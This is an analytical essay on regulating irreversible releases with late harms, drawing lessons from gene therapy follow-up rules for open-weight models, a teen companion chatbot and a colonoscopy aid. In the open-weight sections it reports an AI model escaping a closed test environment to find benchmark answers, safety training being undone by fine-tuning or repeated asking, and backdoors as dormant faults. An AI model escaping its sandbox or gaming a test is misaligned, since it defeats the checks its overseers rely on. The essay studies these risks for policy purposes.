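# Regulating irreversible releases with late harms: what AI governance can take from gene therapy

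## One-time gene therapies and AI deployments with late harms

A gene therapy treats a disease by adding genetic material to a patient's cells or altering the genes already there. Patients usually receive it once, doctors cannot easily reverse it, and some of its possible harms appear only years later. Regulators, chiefly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and its European counterparts, have dealt with this combination since the 1990s. They ask for follow-up of up to fifteen years and sometimes approve products based on early measurements. Insurers and health services sometimes pay for these products according to results. Some uses of artificial intelligence raise similar problems. A developer who publishes a model's trained parameters cannot recall the copies, and harm that a chatbot does to a child may not show until adulthood. Whether the regulators' methods would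 work for AI depends a good deal on why they exist, and people often get that history wrong.

### What a gene therapy does

Most gene therapies use a vector, usually a modified virus, to carry a gene into the patient's cells. Doctors inject some vectors directly into the body. For other treatments, laboratory staff take cells from the patient, expose them to the vector in a dish and send them back for infusion.

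Vectors differ most in what happens to their DNA inside the cell. An integrating vector, such as one built from a gammaretrovirus or a lentivirus, inserts its DNA permanently into the patient's genome. Every descendant of the cell then inherits the new gene, which is why developers favour these vectors for blood stem cells. But developers cannot choose where the DNA goes in. According to the FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), an insertion can disrupt a gene the cell needs or activate a nearby proto-oncogene, a normal gene that can drive cancer when it is too active. Cancer caused by such an insertion is called insertional oncogenesis.

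An AAV (adeno-associated virus) vector delivers a gene that mostly stays outside the genome but can still work for years in cells that rarely divide. The FDA has long classed AAV vectors as lower risk, and it now recommends up to five years of follow-up for them, compared with fifteen for integrating vectors.

Genome editing changes the patient's DNA at a chosen site. The change is permanent even if the editing machinery soon disappears, and the machinery sometimes alters other sites. If developers deliver the machinery with an integrating vector, the patient also carries that vector's risk.

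A patient who reacts badly to a tablet can stop taking it, but a patient can't stop a gene therapy in the same way, because an inserted gene lasts as long as the cell that carries it and that cell's descendants. HealthDay's *Gene Therapy Shows Benefit in Children With X-Linked SCID* describes patients whose blood still contained modified cells up to 10.7 years after a single infusion. The treatment usually depends on this persistence. A gene that disappeared within a month would carry much less long-term risk, but it would not cure an inherited disease.

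Doctors can remove modified blood cells by destroying the patient's bone marrow and replacing it with a donor's, but this is too drastic to count as a recall procedure. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* (Cesana, Cicalese and colleagues, 2024) describes a boy who needed it. He received gene therapy at the age of one for ADA-SCID, an inherited immune deficiency, and developed leukaemia 4.7 years later. During chemotherapy, a second group of modified cells, with an insertion in a different cancer-related gene, grew to account for about a quarter of the DNA that the researchers sampled from his blood and marrow. Those cells disappeared only after doctors irradiated him and gave him stem cells from his mother. He was well 33 months later.

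### The SCID-X1 trials

X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) is a rare disease of boys in which a fault in a single gene, *IL2RG*, leaves them without working T cells. Infections usually kill them in their first year unless doctors can rebuild the immune system. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* (Blanco, Izotova and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for SCID patients in general, survival is above 90 per cent after a stem cell transplant from a matched sibling, but fewer than one in five has such a sibling. With other donors, survival has been roughly 60 to 75 per cent.

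In 1999 a team at the Necker Hospital in Paris began offering gene therapy to boys who had no matched donor. The doctors collected blood stem cells, used a gammaretroviral vector to add a working copy of *IL2RG*, and returned the cells. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London soon started a trial with almost the same protocol. Together the two hospitals treated 20 children, the youngest a month old and the oldest not yet four.

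Doctors saw no significant safety events in the first five French patients during 30 months of follow-up, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. *LMO2-associated clonal T cell proliferation in two patients after gene therapy* (2003) reports that almost three years after treatment, T cells in the two youngest French patients began to multiply out of control. By 2008, four of the ten French patients had developed leukaemia, 31 to 68 months after treatment, according to *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* (2008). Blanco and colleagues count six cases among the 20 patients in both trials, five in Paris and one in London, which appeared two to 14 years after treatment. One of the six patients died. A 2026 review, *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, reports the same six cases and says that 18 of the 20 patients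 are still alive.

The treatment gave nearly a third of these children cancer, but 90 per cent of all those treated survived, a better rate than they could have expected with a transplant from an unmatched donor. The comparison is loose because the numbers are small and the transplant figures mix several forms of SCID and several decades. Still, the trials were not a plain failure. Chemotherapy worked in five of the six cancer cases, and the survivors' corrected immune systems largely recovered afterwards.

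The cancers developed in stages. The vector's DNA had a viral sequence called the long terminal repeat at each end, which contains an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of nearby genes. Gammaretroviral vectors insert preferentially near genes that the cell is already using, because the viral enzyme that inserts them binds to proteins found there. The trial teams had expected insertion to be more or less random, so that a dangerous position would be rare. In a few of the many millions of cells that each child received, the enhancer ended up close to a proto-oncogene, most often *LMO2*, and switched it on.

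That alone did not cause leukaemia. The French patients' cancer cells also carried damage unrelated to the vector, including overactive *NOTCH1* genes, rearranged chromosomes and, in some, the loss of a tumour-suppressing gene. A cell with a bad insertion had to survive and divide until it picked up further mutations, which probably accounts for much of the latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm. The ADA-SCID case fits this account. When Cesana and colleagues tested stored samples of the boy's blood, they found that in the first year about 6 per cent of one class of T cells already carried the insertion later found in the leukaemia. His routine check-ups had shown nothing wrong until 4.5 years after treatment.

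The risk of cancer depends on the disease as well as the vector. Doctors treating ADA-SCID used the same type of vector, and it inserted itself near the same genes. In 2020 Blanco and colleagues wrote that no ADA-SCID patient had developed a malignancy. Cesana and colleagues then described their case, the only one among 43 patients followed. Nobody has fully explained the gap between one in 43 and six in 20. Proposed explanations include the different gene, the different state of the patients' immune systems and the mild chemotherapy that ADA-SCID patients usually receive before the gene therapy.

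The leukaemias halted many other gene therapy trials and led developers to redesign the vector. To make what is called a self-inactivating vector, they deleted the part of the long terminal repeat that contains the viral enhancer and promoter (the sequence that starts a gene's activity) and placed a weaker human promoter inside the vector to drive the therapeutic gene. Some lentiviral versions also carry an insulator, a piece of DNA meant to shield neighbouring genes. In a European and American trial of a self-inactivating gammaretroviral vector for SCID-X1, eight of the first nine infants survived, their T cells recovered about as well as in the original trials, and fewer insertions lay near cancer genes. The last finding is encouraging and fits the mechanism, but it is an early laboratory measure, and the first five French patients had shown no sign of harm at 30 months.

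### Where the fifteen years came from

A popular short version of this history has the SCID-X1 leukaemias producing the fifteen-year follow-up rule. The dates rule that out.

The FDA's worry about retroviral vectors began in 1992, when researchers reported lymphoma in three of ten immunosuppressed monkeys. The monkeys had received bone marrow cells treated with a retroviral vector, in a preparation containing a high level of virus still able to replicate. The FDA issued guidance the next year on testing patients for such virus, and lifelong monitoring became the norm in retroviral trials. *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System* (2002), an FDA planning document, describes a telephone survey from late 2000 of sponsors, the companies or institutions legally responsible for a trial or product. It reports that 89 per cent of the sponsors' trial applications had a lifelong monitoring plan, but that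 almost all of those sponsors had difficulty doing everything the FDA suggested. The FDA had published no long-term recommendations for trials with other vectors.

A patient died in a trial of an adenoviral vector, a type that does not normally integrate into the patient's DNA, and the death was unrelated to insertion. *Workshop on Long-term Follow-up of Participants in Human Gene Transfer Research* (Nyberg, Carter and colleagues, 2004) describes how the FDA then reassessed its guidelines and consulted its outside experts, the Biological Response Modifiers Advisory Committee, at three successive meetings.

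The committee did not favour long follow-up at first. In November 2000, members called the existing retroviral policy unrealistic and wanted government or a non-profit body to run or support any follow-up beyond five years, according to BioCentury's *Tracking gene therapies* (2000). In April 2001 they rejected an FDA proposal to sort trials into tiers by vector (Pink Sheet, *Gene therapy trials*). On 24 October 2001 they settled on fifteen years of follow-up, with attention to new cancers and neurological, autoimmune and blood disorders (Pink Sheet, *Gene Therapy 15-Year Follow-Up In Four AE Categories Suggested By Cmte*).

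According to the FDA's planning document, the committee reasoned that most such conditions would probably appear within months or a few years, but that second cancers and some other toxic effects could take ten years or more. To prepare for the meetings, FDA staff had looked at how long the late effects of other treatments take to emerge. Fifteen years of monitoring was a reduction for retroviral trials, which had faced lifelong monitoring, but a large new demand on every other kind of gene therapy trial.

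The planning document is dated 27 June 2002. Regulators received reports of the first two leukaemias between late 2002 and early 2003, and the French authority suspended its SCID trials. The American committee met again on 10 October 2002 and recommended that all consent forms for retroviral trials mention the French case, according to Pink Sheet's *SCID Event Should Be Included In All Retroviral Therapy Informed Consent*.

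From 2001 the FDA advised sponsors to follow patients for fifteen years, and in November 2006 it put that advice into formal guidance. *Gene Therapy Clinical Trials* (2006) bases the fifteen-year figure on the committee's recommendation. It cites the French leukaemias as the reason for a narrower measure, extra blood tests for patients who had received integrating vectors, to show whether the descendants of one modified cell were taking over. After participants at a 2004 workshop complained that uniform recommendations ignored the differences between products, the FDA also went back to sorting products by vector, and AAV trials no longer needed long follow-up by default.

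Later cases suggest that the committee's fifteen-year window was a good guess but may be slightly short. Cesana and colleagues report that the cancers that followed gammaretroviral gene therapy in SCID-X1 and two other inherited diseases appeared between 1.3 and 14.8 years after treatment. The latest therefore fell inside the window by about ten weeks.

### From trial to use

Before a trial, the sponsor tests the vector in cells and animals, largely to learn where it goes in the body and how long it stays. The sponsor then applies to the FDA, which can block the trial if it finds the risk unreasonable. The FDA also uses a short series of questions about the product to decide whether patients need long-term follow-up. A small number of patients receive the treatment and attend frequent examinations. Those at risk of a delayed adverse event (a harm that appears after the main observation period)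 then move into a longer, less intensive study. If the results persuade the FDA, it licenses the product, the sponsor commits to studying the questions the trials left open, and hospitals begin treating a wider range of people. The evidence can be thin when a product is licensed. *Gene Therapy for β-Haemoglobinopathies*, a 2026 review of treatments for inherited blood disorders, describes most of the available studies as non-randomised trials without a comparison group, often small and with limited follow-up.

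Regulators cannot wait fifteen years to license a treatment for a disease that kills infants, so they and payers have found ways to act before long-term evidence exists. One is long-term follow-up, the planned observation of patients for years after treatment. It cannot remove the product from a patient, but it can detect disease early, and samples from the first patients helped developers design the next generation of vectors.

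A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome too slow to observe. Under accelerated approval, the FDA licenses a product based on such a measurement or an intermediate result, provided that later trials confirm the benefit. In gene therapy for SCID-X1, a child's T-cell count recovers within months and would have predicted the treatment's benefit rather well, but not the risk of leukaemia.

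Under an outcomes-based payment contract, the price depends on how patients fare after treatment. For example, a health service might pay in yearly instalments and stop if the treatment stops working. This moves part of the financial risk of a wrong early judgement onto the manufacturer, but the medical risk stays with the patient.

### What "irreversible" can mean

Calling a product "irreversible" can mean that nobody can recall it, that nobody can stop a person's exposure to it, or that nobody can undo its effects on a person or a society. A product can have one of these properties without the others.

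Gene therapy is only partly reversible. A regulator can recall unused doses, and can suspend treatment overnight, as the French authority did. Exposure is the most clearly irreversible part, because the modified cells go on living in the patient whatever the regulator decides. The effects can be reversed in some patients but not all, since most of the children with leukaemia recovered and one died.

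A regulator has nearly all its influence before release if recall is impossible. When recall is easy but the damage is lasting, the regulator needs to notice the damage early, because a recall cannot undo the harm to people already affected.

### Three AI deployments

Gene therapy regulators know who received the product and on what day, and the person exposed is nearly always the person who might be harmed. AI deployments often lack one or both of these advantages. The following three examples, each with a feared late harm, cover a fair range of cases.

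The first deployment is an open-weight model, a general-purpose AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can copy, run and modify it. Late harm could come from misuse that becomes practical only after release, as people strip out the model's safety training or connect it to new tools. It could also come from a hidden fault, such as a backdoor (harmful behaviour that a particular input triggers), which researchers discover only after thousands of organisations have built the model into their products. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot control the old copies. This is the clearest case of irreversibility of recall, and in one respect it goes further than gene therapy, because an inserted gene stays in the patient who received it, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more. A company that hears about the fault can stop using the model,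 but people defrauded by someone running it have no such choice, and nobody has a list of who is exposed in this way.

A companion chatbot for teenagers presents almost the opposite problem. It runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it or shut it down within hours. Teenagers may talk to it every day as a friend or partner. Some may come to depend on it, and the time they spend with it may replace the friendships and quarrels through which adolescents learn to get on with other people. Shutting it down would not give a twenty-year-old those years back, and could hurt the most attached users, who would lose the companion all at once. The timing of late harms is also hard to plan for. The FDA's advisers could draw on experience with the late effects of other treatments when they chose fifteen years of follow-up, but no comparable record exists for people who grew up with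 a chatbot.

The remaining deployment is a hospital AI aid for colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. The software marks suspected polyps on the live video. The feared late harm is that doctors who rely on the marks gradually lose the skill of spotting polyps unaided. The hospital's detection figures may not fall while the aid is running, so the loss would show only when the software fails, the hospital stops using it, or a doctor moves to a clinic without it. A hospital can switch the aid off in a minute, but doing so would make patients less safe with any doctor who has lost the skill. Practice might restore the skill, but too late for a patient whose missed polyp had already become a cancer. That patient may never have been examined with the software.

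## Deciding whether a release can be undone

A regulator assessing a new gene therapy first needs to know whether it could still harm a patient many years after treatment. The FDA's January 2020 guidance lists five questions for sponsors to answer in order. The first two concern the product's design, and answering the other three usually requires laboratory or animal evidence.

### The FDA's five questions

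1. Does the product use genome editing? If it does, every trial should include long-term follow-up and the sponsor can stop here.
2. Does the sponsor use the vector only on cells outside the body? If so, the sponsor skips to question 4, presumably because question 3 is about what happens to a vector after injection.
3. Does the product persist in animals? If it disappears, the risk of late harm is low and follow-up may be unnecessary.
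4. Does the product insert DNA into the patient's genome, or alter the genome in some other way? If it does, every trial should include follow-up.
5. Can the product lie dormant and become active again, as a herpesvirus can? If it can, every trial should include follow-up. If it can't, the risk is low.

In gene therapy, sponsors test for persistence by looking for the vector's DNA in animal tissue with PCR, a technique that multiplies DNA until a laboratory can measure it. The test should be able to measure fewer than 50 copies per microgram of the animal's own DNA. A product persists if its DNA stays above that threshold at several time points with no clear downward trend.

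A sponsor who doesn't know whether a product persists can either assume that it does or run the animal study. This may be the guidance's most useful rule for other fields, because a sponsor gains nothing by remaining ignorant. The FDA treats integration similarly. If a sponsor cannot study it, the FDA counts the risk as high or unknown and recommends follow-up. The FDA is less strict about dormancy, and may or may not recommend follow-up when studies are inconclusive.

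The FDA also classifies common product types in advance. The table combines this classification with the follow-up periods the FDA recommends elsewhere in the guidance.

| Product or vector | Changes the genome? | Long-term follow-up? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasmid (a small ring of DNA), RNA, poxvirus, adenovirus | No | No | None |
| AAV | No | Depends on the product | Up to 5 years |
| Herpesvirus | No, but can lie dormant and reactivate | Yes | Up to 15 years |
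| Bacteria and other microbes | No, but may persist and reactivate | Depends on the product | Up to 15 years if they cause lasting infection |
| Gammaretrovirus, lentivirus | Yes | Yes | 15 years |
| Transposon (DNA that an enzyme cuts and pastes into the genome) | Yes | Depends on the product | 15 years |
| Genome editing | Yes, permanently | Yes | Up to 15 years |

The FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean a recommendation, so a sponsor isn't bound by it and may propose another approach. But the FDA can halt a trial that lacks follow-up if it decides that the omission exposes patients to an unreasonable risk.

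Confirmed cases have since contradicted the "No" in the AAV row, including tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma, an AAV therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. The FDA does explain in a footnote that "No" also covers products that integrate at very low frequencies, but this qualification is easy to miss. It matters because one dose of an AAV vector can reach an enormous number of cells, and a cancer can start from one of them, so even a very low rate of integration per cell may leave the patient at too much risk.

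The FDA did expect to revise its classes. It describes risk assessment as continuous, and it may recommend follow-up for a trial that began without any if a product that had disappeared in animals persists in patients. Companies also hope for revisions that shorten follow-up. *Refine gene therapy follow-up guidance, expert says* (Oakes, 2020) reports a talk in which Anne-Virginie Eggimann of bluebird bio, which develops lentiviral therapies, hoped that regulators would do this for integrating vectors as data accumulated. The cancer that appeared 14.8 years after a gammaretroviral treatment is a reason not to shorten follow-up quickly, though it involved an older kind of vector.

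### Four questions for AI

A similar sequence for AI has to start with the question of whether a product can be recalled. The FDA can leave this question out because no doctor can simply recall a gene therapy from a patient's cells, so the answer would not help it tell products apart. AI products differ a lot in whether they can be recalled. The remaining three questions follow the FDA's more closely, with inheritance by later models or people replacing integration.

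1. Can the developer recall every copy?
2. Does the effect persist after people stop using the product?
3. Does the effect pass to later models or to other people?
4. Can the effect lie dormant, so that ordinary checks miss it until something sets it off?

The FDA's questions lead to one decision, whether to follow patients, but these four lead to two. The answer about recall determines how much of the safety work has to happen before release, and the other three determine whether someone has to watch for harm afterwards. A developer should therefore answer all four questions, even if the first answer is already worrying.

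| Question | Open-weight model | Companion chatbot for teenagers | Colonoscopy aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer recall it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the effect persist? | Yes | Unknown, so treat as yes | Unknown, so treat as yes until tested |
| Does it pass on? | Yes | Possibly, to later models | Possibly, to trainee doctors |
| Can it lie dormant? | Yes | Unknown, so treat as yes | Yes |

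The open-weight model is the worst case at every step. Its effects persist, because data stolen with its help stay stolen. Its traits pass to any version built from it, and they can also pass to unrelated models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the uneven abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

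A backdoor is the clearest example of dormancy, but people can also discover unwelcome behaviour that nobody planted. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026, weeks after its launch, for escaping a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

The chatbot's provider can withdraw it or return to an earlier version. Nobody knows whether years of daily use have lasting effects on a teenager, and under the FDA's rule the provider would have to assume that they do. If the provider trains the next model on old conversations, the behaviors that kept teenagers talking could carry over to it. Dormancy is harder to judge, because some harm may just develop slowly, while some may stay hidden until a user leaves home or loses access to the chatbot.

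The loss of skill caused by the colonoscopy aid is dormant in almost the FDA's sense, because it shows only when the software is off. The loss could also spread, because doctors who rely on the aid will train the next group, who may never learn to search without it. The hospital can at least test whether the loss persists, by scheduling some sessions with the software off and comparing the number of polyps its doctors find with the number they found before it bought the system.

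The FDA's rule about unknowns carries over well when a developer can quickly test the assumption that effects persist. A gene therapy sponsor can overturn that assumption with an animal study, and a hospital can do so with a few months of sessions. The chatbot's provider has no quick study to run, because the question is about effects in adulthood. If regulators applied the rule strictly, nearly every AI product that children use would end up in the highest class, which would then be too large to help anyone decide where to look first. A workable version would probably presume persistence only where there is a specific reason to fear it, such as heavy daily use by minors.

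### Why publishing weights is final

In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even if Moonshot removed the weights from the site, it could not delete the copies on other people's machines.

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the model is published, because people can copy it and run it on private systems where nobody else can see what they do.

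Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights after release, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Some users won't need to fine-tune. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with attacks without resistance.

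*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice deal with open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

That leaves the period before release, when the most useful thing a developer can do is test the model in the form a criminal would use. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, describes how the company assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested them for dangerous knowledge and practical skill in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling and tested it for general misuse,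 harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking skills, and attempts to escape human control. The company also fine-tuned the models to try to bring out the worst they could do.

The last of these comes closest to the FDA's animal studies, because it examines how the product will behave after release. But the result holds only for the level of effort the company put in. An attacker with more computing power or a better training method could get further.

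### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model, which is the nearest AI counterpart to the redesign of gene therapy vectors after the leukaemias. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because Moonshot measured the result.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how its model learned hacking skills that the company had not set out to teach. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it received more post-training, the stage that follows general training on large amounts of text. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

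Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that Kimi K3, the model's predecessor, scored 33.3 per cent on the same test and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent.

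Moonshot's removal had a small effect. It cut the new model's gain on K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, a reduction of about a sixth. The published model can still exploit four in five of these flaws.

Gene therapy developers could cut the viral enhancer out of the vector and the therapeutic gene still worked, but Moonshot doesn't seem to have had a similarly separate part to remove from its model. Much of the model's hacking skill probably comes from its general ability to read and write code, which Moonshot wanted to keep and customers want to use.

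A second difference is that anyone with enough computing power can train a published model on hacking material, whereas nobody will put the old enhancer back into a treated patient's cells. Removing data should withstand such training better than refusal training does, because the attacker has to teach the model something it lacks instead of unlocking knowledge it already has. How much better is unsettled, and Thinking Machines calls reducing dangerous abilities through data selection an active research question. The question is less pressing for K3.1 Pro, since an attacker would start from a score of 81.

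AISI later ran its own tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a long chain of steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range.

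Even so, other developers should copy Moonshot's method. It trained one version with the removals and one without, and published both scores. A regulator could ask for that comparison from anyone who claims to have made a model safer to publish.

### Measuring risk against what is already available

The case for open weights is serious. Organisations can run a published model on their own computers, adapt it to their work and keep their data to themselves. Some safety research requires access to weights. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise and nobody else could inspect their choices. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

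Some benefits of a release exist only because it is irreversible. AISI counts it as an advantage that a provider cannot change or retire a model others have built on. In gene therapy, persistence likewise brings both benefits and risks.

Defenders of open release also say that regulators should judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what is already available, rather than its total danger. They argue that if a criminal can download an equally capable model today, blocking another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of the benefits. Thinking Machines used this test for Inkling. It also checked whether the model's ease of use or customisation might make harmful abilities more accessible, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

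The reasoning seems sound for a single release, and medicine uses similar reasoning. The fair comparison for the Paris trial was with a transplant from an unmatched donor. But the patient who takes the extra risk also stands to gain, while people whose systems a criminal attacks with an open model may get nothing from its release.

A lot also depends on which models a release is compared with. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and according to Maier it pointed out that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is looser because a closed model comes with monitoring and a provider who can ban users, and the same ability is more dangerous without those safeguards.

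How well K3.1 Pro does by the stricter standard depends on the test. DeepSeek's open model scored higher on Moonshot's exploit tasks, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little there. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on long simulated attacks, so it did give the public something new. A developer allowed to choose the test can probably find one on which the marginal risk is small.

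Price also matters, because an ability that a well-funded group already had can reach many more people when the cost falls. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The argument is weakest when applied to a series of releases. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was the strongest open model that the British and American testers had seen, and it solved a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks. By late October two open models solved more than 80 per cent. If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, every step can look small and nobody has to justify the total increase. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a set date, or by adding a ceiling that no open model may pass, regardless of what rivals have released.

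Supporters can fairly reply that a ceiling only gains time, but even a few months help if defenders use them to repair the flaws found with closed models. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

### When a successor inherits its parent's class

Developers and users constantly make new versions of published models, and no regulator could examine each one from the beginning. The FDA has a similar problem with related products, and it lets a sponsor rely on evidence from a similar product under some conditions.

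It gives two examples. In the first, a sponsor has a new plasmid that carries a different gene from an earlier plasmid but has the same formulation and route into the body. A published study showing that the earlier plasmid disappeared may be enough. In the second, doctors previously injected the product into tumours, and the sponsor now wants to inject it into a vein. The earlier evidence is not enough, because nobody has shown what happens when the product travels through the whole body.

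The FDA looks at whether a change could affect the relevant property. Swapping the gene a plasmid carries probably doesn't alter how long the plasmid lasts, but a new route of administration might. The same approach works for AI if regulators apply it to each of the four questions separately.

Whether a developer can recall a model depends on how it distributes the model. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers the result only through its own servers, it can withdraw its version, even though nobody can withdraw the original. If it publishes the new weights, it cannot withdraw its version either.

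A model's dangerous abilities depend on its training, as Moonshot AI's Kimi models show. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, had examined K3 in July. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. A regulator who had classed K3 as well behind the frontier and given K3.1 Pro the same classification would have been badly wrong three months later.

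The amount of further training and any new tools the model can use are better triggers for new tests than the developer's intent. An exception for developers who train a model to hack would not have covered Moonshot, which had no such intention. If a small business fine-tunes a model to answer customers in its own tone, the new model could reasonably inherit the parent's class, particularly if the original developer had already tested a worst-case fine-tuned version.

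If researchers find a hidden fault in a model, such as a backdoor, everyone who has built on that model should assume that their version has it too until they can show otherwise. A reassuring finding, by contrast, should carry over to a modified version only with evidence that it still holds after the change.

The FDA's example of a new route has an AI equivalent that involves no retraining. A general chatbot may have a good record with adults who use it at work. If its provider gives it a name and a personality and offers it to fourteen-year-olds as a friend, the weights are the same but the exposure is new, and the record with adults is little help in predicting how long the effects on a teenager will last.

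## Deciding whether to release now, wait or start small

When nobody can undo a release, its timing matters as much as the decision to allow it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why in 1974. A government that builds on a wild valley cannot restore the valley if it later learns that the valley was worth more than the buildings, but a government that waits can still build. Keeping that choice open has value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk, as long as useful information arrives in the meantime. A calculation that compares only the average gains and losses of building today leaves out this value, so it favours irreversible projects too often.

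### A worked example

Suppose a product gives society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and carries a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 200. The regulator can allow its release now, wait, or start small.

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 0 |
| Wait one period for a clear answer, then release if safe | 90% of 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
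| Release to 5% now, get a clear answer, then release to the rest if safe | 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 | 5% of 20 = 1 | About 8.5 |

Waiting is worth slightly more than the trial, but only because the regulator learns about the harm even if nobody uses the product. If people can learn about the harm only by using the product, a regulator who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing then would be worth 10 minus 20, or −10, so the regulator would never release, waiting would be worth 0, and the trial would be the best choice.

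Both advantages disappear if the latency is longer than the wait. The chance of harm is still 10 per cent when the second period begins, and the regulator's best choice is to refuse release, which leaves society no better off than full release at the start. A regulator who takes the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety does worse. Waiting and then releasing to everyone is worth −10, and a trial followed by full release is worth −9.5, because society takes on the whole expected loss in return for one period's benefit or slightly more.

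In most real cases, waiting might expose a harm but isn't certain to. Let q be the probability that a harm, if there is one, appears before the regulator has to decide. Waiting, and then releasing if nothing has appeared, is worth 19q − 10. This is 9 when q is 1 and zero when q is about 0.53, so with these numbers waiting is useful only if it has a better than even chance of exposing the harm. A 30-month pause after the first French SCID-X1 patients were treated would have been too short, since the earliest leukaemia in that trial appeared 31 months after treatment.

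### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose output grows faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether such a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it look less likely.

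In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain in output is larger than

*(probability that a disaster is coming) × (rate at which it would arrive) × (chance that the sector is stuck) × (loss if it is stuck).*

The first term shrinks as years pass without a disaster. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore adopt first, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster.

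In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and leave half of the adopting sectors stuck with the new technology. Twenty years without a disaster then reduce its estimated chance only to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth slows adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the gains lie far in the future. The assumed 20 per cent chance is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so the 40 years is not a forecast.

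In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, people learn only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

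When adoption is reversible, what the regulator learns from it can justify moving fast, even if the first period is likely to bring a loss. Suppose AI gives a benefit of 10 per period but has a 25 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 per period. Adopting it everywhere loses 2.5 on average in the first period. The regulator then knows whether the technology is harmful and withdraws it if so. Otherwise it stays in use and yields another 10, which adds 7.5 on average. The expected total over the two periods is 5, compared with zero for a regulator who waits and learns nothing about the harm.

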